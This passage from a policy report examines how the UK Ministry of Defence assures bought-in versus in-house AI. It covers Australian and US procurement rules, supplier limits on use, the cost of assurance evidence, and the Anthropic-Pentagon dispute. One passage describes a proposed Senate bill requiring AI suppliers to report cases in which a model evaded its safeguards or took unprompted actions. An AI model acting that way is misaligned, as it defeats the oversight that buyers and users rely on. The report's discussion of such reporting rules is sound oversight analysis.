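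### Australia's model clauses

In March 2025, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published contract clauses for AI, for use across the federal government. AGS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025), from the government's own lawyers, explains the main ones. A seller must build the system for the buyer's intended use, test and monitor it for problems including model drift, and comply with laws that come into force during the contract. The seller may not feed the buyer's data into an AI system unless the contract allows it, which would help keep the Army's test footage out of the company's training data.

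The Australian clauses also require sellers to report serious harm, keep records about training data, and include a "circuit breaker" that can stop the system immediately, according to *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, 2025). A buyer would want both these clauses, which deal more with how the system behaves after delivery, and the DEFCONs, which deal mainly with who owns information and who may use it.

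However, the Australian clauses are optional, and the most detailed set is for systems that a seller develops for the buyer. In July 2025 the agency had not yet written its clauses for ready-made software with AI features. AGS suggests that buyers of such products adapt the existing clauses. Much like the DEFCONs, the Australian clauses therefore fit a commissioned detector better than one already on the market. The summaries by AGS and by Dawson and colleagues do not mention escrow, step-in rights or a right to keep an old version.

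Dawson and colleagues, who are commercial lawyers, also think the clauses favour buyers and pay too little attention to the buyer's role in making AI work. They have a point, because it would be unfair to hold the traffic company responsible if the Army fitted a cheaper camera and detection fell to 80 percent. A better contract would require the company to report changes to the model and the Army to report changes to its cameras and missions, since each will usually be the first to know about its own changes.

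### Suppliers' limits on use

A supplier may also want control over what the armed forces do with its product. *AI in defence* (2026), an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, illustrates this with a fictional product called Raven Assist. A UK defence organisation buys it urgently to sort sensor data, so that analysts can spot threats sooner. The supplier's standard terms forbid customers to use it to select or guide lethal force, and require specific approval for some kinds of surveillance. The supplier insists on audit logs and access controls, and it may suspend the service if the customer breaks the rules.

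The customer first uses Raven Assist for analysis and training. Then people begin to rely on it closer to live missions, and a contractor connects it to another system that supports operational decisions. The supplier later learns that material from Raven Assist was one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone.

The customer replies that a human made the decision and that Raven Assist was only one factor. It may also object to a private company restricting what a state can lawfully do to defend itself, particularly when soldiers have come to depend on the product. The supplier says it wrote the restriction to keep its product away from decisions like this, where it is hard to defend a distinction between informing an attack and guiding one. It could also have a technical reason if it tested Raven Assist only for sorting data. Both positions are reasonable, and the words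 "no lethal targeting" do not settle the dispute. Anthropic and the US Defense Department have had a real dispute over similar limits.

Hogan Lovells recommend that suppliers back up the restrictions they care about most with technical controls, such as permissions and approval steps. These would protect the supplier better than contract wording, but could be worse for the customer. The two sides can argue over an alleged breach of contract while the system keeps running, but if the supplier can lock the system remotely, the analysts may lose it in the middle of a mission.

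Army programmers could object to a new use of their system, but a commander could overrule them. The Army might therefore have less control over a bought-in system than an in-house one, even if it is equally confident in how well each works. Paragraph 198 requires equal confidence and does not mention control. But a system that a supplier can switch off is less dependable than one that it cannot, so the Army should include suspension by the supplier in its hazard analysis, alongside jamming and hardware faults.

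The supplier's restriction also helps the Army, because it may be a warning that nobody has tested the product for that job. In the Raven Assist case, the MOD should have found the problem through its own rules before the supplier raised it. Moving from sorting data to supporting drone missions calls for a fresh ethical risk assessment, and would have done so even if the MOD had built Raven Assist itself.

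The contract could require both sides to review any new use or connection before it goes live. It could also limit what the supplier may suspend. In this case, the supplier could cut the connection to the system that helps to direct drones and leave the analysts' screens working. That would protect the supplier's main interest without taking away a tool that the customer was using as agreed. However, engineers would have to build separate permissions for each use from the start. The parties should settle these terms early because, as Hogan Lovells point out, public procurement rules often limit how far they can change a contract once it is awarded.

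The MOD could go further and insist on a copy that runs on the MOD's own computers, so that the supplier could not suspend it remotely. The supplier could still refuse to update the copy, which would then become less useful each time the enemy changed its equipment or tactics.

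## What the requirement costs buyers and suppliers

Nearly everything the Army has asked of the traffic company, from flight records to a supported copy of version 4, costs the company money. The company can raise its price, accept a smaller profit or decline to bid. The requirement also takes up Army specialists' time and leaves the Army without a detector for weeks. There appears to be no public estimate of what JSP 936 adds to the price of an AI product, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it from the work involved.

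Assurance equivalence accounts for only part of the cost of assurance. Army programmers would also have to log their flights and test their detector, and a sensible buyer would run some tests under any rule. The requirement itself costs what the Army and the company would save if purchased systems could meet a lower standard. Most complaints about cost concern the total, and many concern defence purchasing in general.

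### Preparing evidence and protecting secrets

Suppose the traffic company needs 1,200 hours, at £75 an hour, to collect its records, write a system card and answer the Army's questions. That £90,000 would be 30 percent of a £300,000 contract but less than half a percent of a £20 million one. If the Army wants all the evidence before it picks a winner, and the company wins one bid in four, it will spend £360,000 on evidence for every £300,000 contract it wins. These figures are invented, but any cost that barely changes with the size of the contract will take a larger share of a small one. The Army could reduce bidders' costs by asking all of them for a short summary and only the likely winner for the rest.

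Disclosure can cost a company more than the paperwork does, because a competitor that learned how the company cleaned its photographs could copy the method. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about certifying machinery, suggests dividing an assurance case into modules and hiding the contents of some of them. The company's records would stay secret, but the Army would have to trust an assessor's word on what they contain.

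Using the Army's data can also add to a supplier's costs. Under paragraph 168 of JSP 936, a model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. If the traffic company retrains its detector on secret drone footage, it can no longer sell that version to traffic planners or let uncleared engineers work on it. It would have to maintain a separate military version, perhaps for one customer.

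### Clearances and secure test sites

Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that secrecy narrows the choice of suppliers. Defence and security bodies may need cleared staff or "List X" contractors, which are companies approved to hold classified material on their own premises. Police forces that could not describe their needs openly tended to return to the same few vetted companies. The study, for The Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, drew on official guidance, public information and 15 interviews with people in government and industry between August and October 2025.

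The same could easily happen to the Army. Vetting the traffic company might take longer than testing its detector, so a project manager with a deadline has a reason to choose a weaker product from a company that already has clearance. An in-house team avoids this delay because its members went through vetting when they joined.

Secure test sites are also scarce. Karner and colleagues report that defence has limited secure computing and that some organisations lack realistic places to test AI repeatedly. QinetiQ, a British defence company, can already test equipment at 16 MOD sites. CSIS wants the AI Model Arena to have permanent funding and secure facilities for testing models at the right classification level. If the MOD provides the site, the traffic company does not have to build one for a single contract. But every supplier would then be waiting for the same few sites, and Karner and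 colleagues warn that a shared laboratory can become a bottleneck.

### The buyer's specialists

Buyers get little use from evidence they cannot judge. Karner and colleagues found that government buyers struggle to say what assurance they need, and that procurement staff may not know what evidence they can request. This can raise costs for suppliers, since a buyer who doesn't know which documents matter may ask for all of them.

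Meeting the requirement could take many specialists. Commercial X, a small MOD team that buys digital products, has supported 970 contracts since 2023, or roughly 300 a year, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises a July letter to a parliamentary committee. If one in ten of the contracts each year involved AI that needed two specialists for ten weeks, this one team's purchases would occupy about 13 specialists full time.

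CSIS proposes two levels of training. Every procurement officer would learn the basics, because suppliers increasingly put AI into products sold for other purposes. Officers who manage riskier AI purchases would study evaluation, data rights and assurance in depth. Commercial X has already helped develop a course called "How to buy AI". Until enough people are trained, CSIS suggests bringing in experts from industry and universities for fixed terms or as reservists. This would help quickly, though an expert on loan from an AI company should not assess that company's products or its competitors'.

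### Fitting assurance into three months

In April 2026, the MOD opened a purchasing route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products that is supposed to take three months. CSIS compares this with an earlier average of 6.5 years for contracts worth more than £20 million, but the comparison exaggerates the change for AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Pollard gave official averages in October 2025 of six years for major projects such as frigates and three years for upgrades such as new sensors. Neither category is much like buying finished software.

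Small digital purchases were already much faster. Jim Carter, the MOD's commercial director-general, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee in June 2026 that Commercial X took an average of 54 days to reach a contract, over about 940 contracts, and 44 days in the current year (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He did not say how many of these contracts involved AI or how much testing came before them.

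Three months is also a target, and in November 2025 Pollard said that the MOD had set no date for achieving it (Parallel Parliament has the answer). Nor is it entirely clear what has to happen within the three months. UK Defence Journal explains that "time to first contract" runs from identifying a requirement to signing with a supplier, but Pollard's target for the fast route is for "acquisition cycles", which might include delivery. Airforce Technology treats all the targets as times to contract. On that reading, the Army might plan its 13 weeks like this:

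| Weeks | Work before signing |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Take legal advice, assess the ethical risk and hazards, and write the specification |
| 4–6 | Check the suppliers' competence, records and security |
| 7–10 | Test the two best detectors on new Army footage |
| 11–13 | Agree rights over data and updates, and sign |

The plan is tight but possible, and testing is its weak point. In four weeks the drones would film about 800 protected vehicles. Even if a detector made no errors on them, that would show only that it mislabels fewer than about 1 in 270. Proving that it meets the Army's limit of 1 in 1,000 would take 15 weeks of filming, longer than the whole route. Testing for a purchase that began in April would also have no new footage of snow.

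The Army can avoid this problem by doing some of the work before the three months begin. If it already had a library of 2,995 suitable encounters, filmed in every season and never shown to a supplier, it could run both detectors on them in a day. Otherwise, it could sign in week 13 on condition that nobody uses the detector on operations until it passes the remaining tests. The contract would have to let the Army cancel at little cost if the detector failed, because officials who have paid for a product will be reluctant to reject it.

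A low-risk tool, such as one that translates canteen notices, can therefore meet JSP 936 within three months. For the detector, three months is enough to reach a contract but probably not to justify using the product, unless the Army has prepared in advance. CSIS recommends that each stage of a fast contract produce evidence proportionate to the risk, and that suppliers progress based on that evidence, which would suit the detector well. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which tested a method for outside assessors, says that when resources are short, assurance may be most valuable early. A few days of questions in week 4 might reveal that the traffic company has never trained its model on pictures of snow, and save the Army a month of testing.

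### Who is left out

Ten companies received just over 39 percent of the Ministry of Defence's (MOD) procurement spending in 2024/25, according to *MOD trade, industry and contracts* (2025). BAE Systems alone received 16.3 percent. The MOD awarded 49 percent of new contracts without competition, the highest level since 2015/16. The Single Source Regulations Office reports that only 28 of the 798 contracts it has overseen since April 2015 have been with companies that described themselves as small or medium-sized. Such firms hold 24 percent of the 2,046 subcontracts worth £1 million or more, so a small AI company may find it easier to sell to a large contractor than to the MOD.

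Working under a large contractor could spare the traffic company some of the paperwork, since the contractor would have compliance staff and cleared offices. But the contractor might demand the detector's secrets, or pass down every clause in its own contract without explaining which ones matter. Karner and colleagues also note that a start-up selling assurance may be unable to accept a risky project, uncertain funding or the loss of rights in a tool it has developed. A small developer is in much the same position.

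Large AI companies can afford the paperwork but may still refuse to disclose. Babcock, an engineering contractor, got 63 percent of its global revenue from the MOD in 2024/25, so it has a strong reason to accept the MOD's terms. A company that sells a general-purpose model worldwide has far less reason to reveal its training data for one defence customer. An equivalence rule meant to treat suppliers alike would favour the most powerful ones if the MOD makes exceptions for companies too important to lose and enforces every requirement on companies that need the money.

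An open-source project may have nobody to sign a contract. If the traffic company builds an open-source model into its product, it has to defend that choice under paragraph 201, but if the Army downloads the model itself, the Army has to assemble the evidence. The Army can inspect the published files freely, which it cannot do with most commercial products, although many projects publish a model's weights without its training data. It could also pay a company to test and maintain the model and to answer for it when it fails.

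### Separating assurance from slow procurement

None of these figures shows that assurance drives suppliers away. The ten largest suppliers had the same share of spending in the previous financial year, which ended before the MOD published JSP 936. Much of that money goes on submarines and aircraft, which few AI start-ups would want to build. Some barriers are also unrelated to evidence. For some contracts, a company cannot bid unless it is on a list of pre-approved suppliers, however good its assurance case. In 2024, the MOD awarded almost £5 billion of contracts through ten such lists, and Tussell, a procurement data firm, found that most of them had fewer than 20 suppliers.

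Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the same MOD teams buy equipment for Ukraine at "breakneck speed" and for British forces much more slowly. She blamed "the system, the spend controls and process". She deliberately left safety out of that explanation, but said that the MOD spends a lot of time making sure equipment is safe for British users. Because purchases for Ukraine differ from those for British forces in both spending controls and safety checks, comparing them cannot show how much of the delay comes from each.

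Kapusta and colleagues attribute slow adoption in the US Defense Department to combined uncertainty about development, testing, assurance, acquisition, processes and requirements. Goussac and Boulanin report that technology companies argue cumbersome procedures deter firms like them from defence work, but these companies would benefit from lighter procedures of every kind.

There is some evidence against a strong deterrent effect. Carter said that 66 percent of Commercial X's contracts were with small and medium-sized firms. Half of the 26 suppliers on a £900 million framework for AI decision support are small or medium-sized British firms, according to CSIS. But these figures cover only companies that won, not those that read the requirements and gave up. The MOD could ask companies that withdraw from bidding which requirement stopped them. If most named clearance or payment terms, weakening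 the tests would bring in few new suppliers and make the products less trustworthy.

### Making evidence cheaper

The MOD can reduce the burden most easily by asking for less evidence where less can go wrong. Paragraph 16 of JSP 936 already recommends applying the policy in proportion to the maturity and nature of the AI. A tool for canteen notices might need only a model card, a security check and a day of testing. The reduction has to depend on the use, not the supplier's size. If the MOD wants more small firms to bid, it can pay for part of their evidence. Karner and colleagues list subsidies among the possible remedies, along with simple worksheets and multi-year partnerships.

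Proportionality also tempts a project team to argue for a "moderate" rating if a "major" one would cost £90,000 more and take two months longer. Somebody outside the team should check ratings that fall near a boundary.

Published expectations would help suppliers of every size. Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test methods, so that suppliers can build to them and avoid expensive changes later. For example, recording which flight each photograph came from costs almost nothing on the day but may be impossible three years later. Karner and colleagues' interviewees said JSP 936 is useful for starting conversations about assurance but needs more detail. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive in June 2026 and found eight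 areas of difficulty in applying it, including how to judge whether evidence is adequate.

The MOD cannot simply copy the missing numbers from civil government. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents on assuring AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

Reusing evidence would save the most work for a company with several defence customers. Suppose 800 of the traffic company's 1,200 hours go on matters that are the same for every buyer, such as its components, its staff and the history of its data. If the Navy then wants the detector for harbour surveillance and accepts what the Army has already checked, the company should need only 400 more hours, mostly to show that the detector works over water. Lee (2026), in *Defence AI*, describes the MOD's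 oversight of language models as fragmented, with responsibility spread across the organisation and no single approved framework. Lee works for a security company that could profit from fixing this, but if the description is right, suppliers would have to answer the same questions repeatedly. The saving also applies only to the version of the detector that the Army checked.

Shared test platforms spread the cost of footage, computers and specialists over many products. They work best for a model that can run on its own. Karner and colleagues point out that AI that is part of a larger system is hard to test in competitions such as the Arena's, so the Army would still have to pay for flights with its own drones and analysts.

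### The market for outside assurance

In the answer restating the equivalence rule, Pollard said the MOD would look to use Britain's third-party assurance market (Parallel Parliament), but Karner and colleagues found that the market is not ready for this. Intelligence agencies started early and built their own assurance teams when there was hardly anyone to hire, so they now use outsiders mainly for specialised tests. Defence has long experience of testing dangerous equipment, but interviewees called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". Several thought outside help was "critical" because the MOD lacks the people and money to do everything itself.

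Some of the obstacles reinforce each other. Buyers hesitate because they cannot tell good assessors from bad ones, and assessors hesitate to invest because contracts are short and may end after a pilot. Assessors also struggle to get the data and operational details they need. Many assessors concentrate on the most advanced general-purpose models, while the MOD has to assure a much wider range of systems, including narrow ones like the vehicle detector. Some officials distrust outsiders, and others assume that anything the MOD has bought has already been assured.

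Fifteen interviews across defence, intelligence and policing cannot show how common each problem is, and the researchers present their work as groundwork for a larger study. They also wanted to learn how the market could grow, so they had less reason to ask whether the money would be better spent on MOD testers. Still, buyers and sellers of assurance described many of the same difficulties, which makes the general picture credible.

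The government's answer is the *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025. According to Karner and colleagues and CSIS, the department plans a professional certification scheme, a framework of the skills assessors need, and an £11 million innovation fund that was due to open in spring 2026. AI assurance contributed an estimated £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the roadmap forecasts that this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. Because the forecast depends on that condition, it is weak evidence that the MOD will find enough assessors in the next few years.

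CSIS proposes that a civil certificate should count as a first qualification for defence work, with extra defence requirements covering military operations, law and security. Its precedent is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic cyber security that companies must hold for certain MOD contracts. A company can show the same certificate to many customers, and AI assurance needs to be reusable in the same way to keep costs down.

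Cyber Essentials is a less helpful precedent for judging whether a product is good enough. It checks for standard precautions that make sense in almost any office, but a detector's fitness depends on its use, so no general certificate could establish it. The planned civil scheme would certify assessors. That would help the Army hire a competent one, who would still have to test the detector for the Army's purpose.

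### Who pays the assessor

An assessor paid by the traffic company has a reason to go easy on the detector, because the company decides whom to hire next time. Karner and colleagues' interviewees wanted independent tests because they thought suppliers were trying to "mark their own homework", and a friendly assessor would be little better. The company might also try several assessors and show the Army only the best report. If a poor detector had a one in five chance of passing with any single assessor, a company that tried three would have almost an even chance of a pass. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* identifies the lack of objective criteria as a problem, since different auditors would ideally reach the same result.

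Assessors risk losing their certification only if somebody discovers their bad work. If the MOD repeated one in ten tests, chosen at random, an assessor who passed five poor products would have about a 41 percent chance of being caught, which might worry a firm whose business depends on its certificate. The MOD should also require suppliers to disclose every assessment they have commissioned, including unfinished ones.

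An official interviewed by Karner and colleagues preferred that the government set the criteria, suppliers and their assessors gather evidence on whether the criteria are met, and the government check the result with its own or hired testers. Suppliers would bear most of the cost and the state would still make the decision, but the final check requires specialists the MOD is short of.

CSIS goes further and proposes that the MOD buy assurance directly, under contracts separate from those for the AI, with the Defence AI Centre specifying the work. This is the best of the replies for high-risk systems, because the traffic company could not choose its assessor or suppress the report, and a small firm would not have to pay for the assessment. The MOD could limit the expense by paying only for products that had already done well in a cheaper test.

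Direct payment does not remove every conflict of interest. An Army project manager who needs a detector by March may not welcome a critical report in February, and a testing firm that depends on MOD work will know this. QinetiQ, for instance, gets 61 percent of its global revenue from the MOD. Such dependence is a reason for the Defence AI Centre, rather than the project manager, to choose the assessor and receive the report first, though it is not evidence that QinetiQ's tests are biased. The contract should also name whoever will run the tests. When British police wanted an independent check of live facial recognition, they went to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company.

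The same conflict of interest exists inside the department. If Army programmers built the detector and Army testers approved it, both would answer to the same commanders and might want the same result. A department that requires an independent assessment of the traffic company's system should therefore require one for its own detector, at least where a mistake could kill someone.

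## How the United States and Australia treat bought-in AI

Neither the United States nor Australia appears to have a public rule like paragraph 198, which requires equal confidence in bought-in and in-house AI. Each has rules that cover all the AI its forces use, whatever its origin. The United States also imposes some duties on suppliers alone, and since January 2026 Pentagon leaders have pressed officials to field commercial models quickly. If the traffic company sold its vehicle detector to all three armies, it would have to produce different evidence for each. British officials might have to decide how far to rely on an American or Australian check.

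### An American preference for commercial AI

The closest American counterpart to JSP 936 is *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June. It governs AI in the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and replaces a memorandum from the previous administration. Agencies must test whatever AI they adopt and make sure it is designed to be reliable and robust and to let people steer and control it. These requirements apply to both commercial products and systems written by an agency's own programmers, since an agency can adopt either.

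Origin matters more when agencies decide what to adopt. They are to adapt commercial or open-source technology, and may develop AI internally where security or mission limits make a commercial solution inappropriate. Army programmers in Texas who wanted to write their own vehicle detector would therefore have to explain why the traffic company's detector was unsuitable. Because of this preference, American buyers will often have no in-house system to compare with the one they buy.

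The memorandum is stricter with suppliers about control. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The US Army can meet this requirement fairly easily if the detector is a file on the drone, but if the drone sends its video to the traffic company's computers, the company would have to give up its power to change the model overnight. Paragraph 198 does not mention control, so on this point American policy requires more of a purchase than British policy does.

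The two countries also expect different things of a system outside its intended conditions. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. The MOD accepts that nobody can expect AI to be reliable in such conditions and asks only that it behave safely. If testers took the American definition literally, almost any daylight detector would fail it at night, whoever built it, but they will presumably interpret it less strictly.

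The testing methods are still unsettled. The White House gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security, but it is unclear whether they met the deadline. White House and cyber officials are to review the methods, which will then be published "where appropriate", so suppliers may never see all of them.

### Thirty days to deploy a new model

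The main pressure on American buyers comes from an earlier document, an AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed on 9 January. In it, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, called for the latest AI models to reach its forces within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose models. Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they slow fielding, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

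The 30-day target has some merit. New models are often better than old ones, and a headquarters that kept a year-old model would also keep its known faults. For a tool that drafts routine letters, a month is plenty of time to run a few hundred examples and look for problems.

The deadline after a model's public release is far too short for the riskiest uses. The drones would need about 15 weeks to film enough protected vehicles to show that the detector meets its limit of 1 in 1,000. Hegseth clearly had general-purpose models in mind, not drone software, but the strategy calls for rapid updates "across all echelons" and does not set a slower timetable for dangerous uses. A model that the department trained for itself would not face the deadline, because it would have no public release. The pressure to cut testing short therefore falls mainly on bought-in models, which tend to need the most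 testing because the buyer knows least about them.

### Who tests and who may waive

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It covers buying as well as developing weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Developers must test the weapons realistically and run regression tests after changes, as JSP 936 also requires. The traffic company's detector would probably fall outside the directive while an analyst checks its labels, but not if somebody connected it directly to the guns.

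This directive may be about to change. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary until early September 2026 to issue an update, and it is unclear whether one exists. In June, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) said the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. A supplier designing a weapon now has to guess what evidence the next version will require.

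A separate Pentagon manual, from December 2024, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which means trying them with ordinary users in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that wrote the manual, oversees testing of major programmes. The individual services do most of the testing, and a small purchase like the detector would probably never reach that office.

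That office has also shrunk. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered it to drop any functions that the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reports that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) quotes GAO's warning that weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

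GAO was writing about weapons in general, and the cuts affect all systems, whether bought in or built in-house. But they probably reduce confidence in bought-in systems more, because the buyer of a finished product may have little evidence except test results.

The January strategy also made waivers easier. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive the law that stops major weapon programmes from entering full production before they complete operational tests. It could apparently waive many of the department's own rules, which might include parts of the testing manual. The detector would cost too little for that law to cover it, so its tests would be easier to waive than a new fighter aircraft's.

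British teams can also tailor requirements, but under JSP 936 they must assess the risk this adds and may not adopt AI with too much assurance risk. The American strategy attaches no such conditions to the board's power. The board may well impose its own conditions, and may have used its power sparingly, but allies and suppliers cannot tell without a public list of its waivers.

### A draft guide to testing finished products

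GAO has also drafted a *Testing and Evaluation Guide* (GAO-26-108068) on how agencies should test commercial products before they buy them. It published the exposure draft on 14 September 2026, and anyone may comment until 14 December. The guide is for testers, programme managers and procurement officials across the federal government, which spends billions of dollars a year on products such as airport scanners and ship sensors. GAO wrote it partly because it had found problems in how agencies test, and because agencies had no accepted way of sharing good practice.

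The GAO's draft guide has five steps for agencies, from planning a test to reporting the results. It separates mission-critical systems, whose failure could kill people, from noncritical ones that need less testing (Jamison, 2026, *GAO Releases Draft Guide on COTS Testing & Evaluation*). This distinction resembles the British principle of proportionality. Vendors can use the guide to compare their products with an agency's requirements.

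The GAO guide is of limited use for AI because it covers complete, technically sophisticated hardware systems, which generally include software, but not standalone software. It would apply to a whole drone if the US Army bought it with the detector already installed, but not if the Army downloaded the same detector onto drones it already owned, although an error would be just as dangerous. The guide also excludes foundation models that run as a cloud service. Because it collects best practices, an agency could ignore even the final version without breaking a rule, though GAO might later use it to criticise that agency.

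### What American suppliers must disclose

The most specific American demand for evidence from AI suppliers concerns "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in large language models, and has little to do with safety. John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent buyers guidance on these principles on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory. The principles come from a 2025 executive order by President Trump. Models that federal agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and avoid favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

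Tenaglia's guidance includes a template for choosing what a supplier must disclose, instructions telling bidders which documents they must provide, and language for the final contract. Buyers can adapt these to the risk and context of each purchase. The Pentagon must obtain enough information to judge whether a model complies, but the guidance notes that companies closer to the original developer will generally have more to disclose. A firm that sells a training platform built on somebody else's model might be able to explain the instructions it gives the model but say very little about how the developer trained it. It is unclear what a buyer should do if such a firm cannot supply enough information.

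Part of this is useful assurance evidence. An intelligence officer would want to know whether a model flags contradictions between two intercepted messages. However, a politically neutral model may still misread Arabic or invent a map reference, and the principles would not help anyone find out how often. They also treat origin differently from paragraph 198, because the order covers models that agencies buy. A language model that Pentagon staff trained from scratch would seem to be exempt from the paperwork, even if it were more biased than any commercial model.

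A Senate bill would require more relevant evidence. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, any suspected sabotage or theft, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions.

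The companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their submissions were still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying behaviour after realising it was serious.

This would fill a gap that British buyers also face. JSP 936 requires information about a model's known errors, but a supplier to the MOD must report errors it discovers after the sale only if its contract says so. The bill's weakness is that its threshold depends on money. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, so they might qualify, but a $300,000 detector would not, even if it helped to choose targets. The bill would also collect reports without requiring anyone to test the models.

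The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then. The senators' reasons differ enough to attract support from both parties. Gillibrand worries that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without guardrails, while Banks stresses the danger that adversaries will steal it.

### The Army's command prototype

In September 2025 the US Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote an internal memo about a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, software that gives soldiers and commanders shared access to live data. Anduril led the team that built it, which included Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. According to Reuters and Breaking Defense, which reported on the memo in early October, Chiulli called for the Army to treat the prototype as "very high risk". The Army could not control which users saw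 what, could not see what they were doing, and could not verify that the software was secure. Some outside companies' applications on the platform had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities.

The companies and Chiulli's superiors gave a more reassuring account. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of the programme, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses. The Army later said it had mitigated the critical problems.

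Both accounts could be true, because the prototype might have been as bad as Chiulli thought in early September and much better by October. But the public reports included no retest results, so outsiders cannot verify the Army's claim that it improved.

Much of the system was in-house by the British definition, since the companies built it under contract for the Army, so the case is not a warning about buying from technology companies. The bought-in parts were the commercial platforms and the applications that ran on them. Chiulli's complaint describes a failure of equivalence, because the Army let some outside applications onto the platform without its usual assessment.

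The memo does not show that Army programmers would have done better. Nobody published a comparable review of an Army-built prototype at the same stage, and such a review might have found just as many flaws. The memo also dealt with access controls, logs and insecure code. A system could pass all of those checks and still contain a model that mistakes ambulances for army trucks.

The fixes are more encouraging. The Army had the authority to inspect the prototype and a continuing contract with its developers, so it could find problems early and get them repaired within weeks. The buyer of a finished product from a company with hundreds of other customers would have less influence over how soon the company fixed problems.

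### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who decides how the armed forces may use a model. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The January strategy called for models free of usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications, and ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services within 180 days.

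Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the appeal court's opinion to describe what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

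Government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its limits had been crossed. Anthropic said it could not do this once Claude was running on the government's systems. It sued, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it, two to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented the kind of security risk covered by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

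On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also said the Secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Pentagon told CNBC it does not comment on pending litigation.

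Anthropic's supporters have different interests. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials have asked the full court to hear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, so the ruling stands for now.

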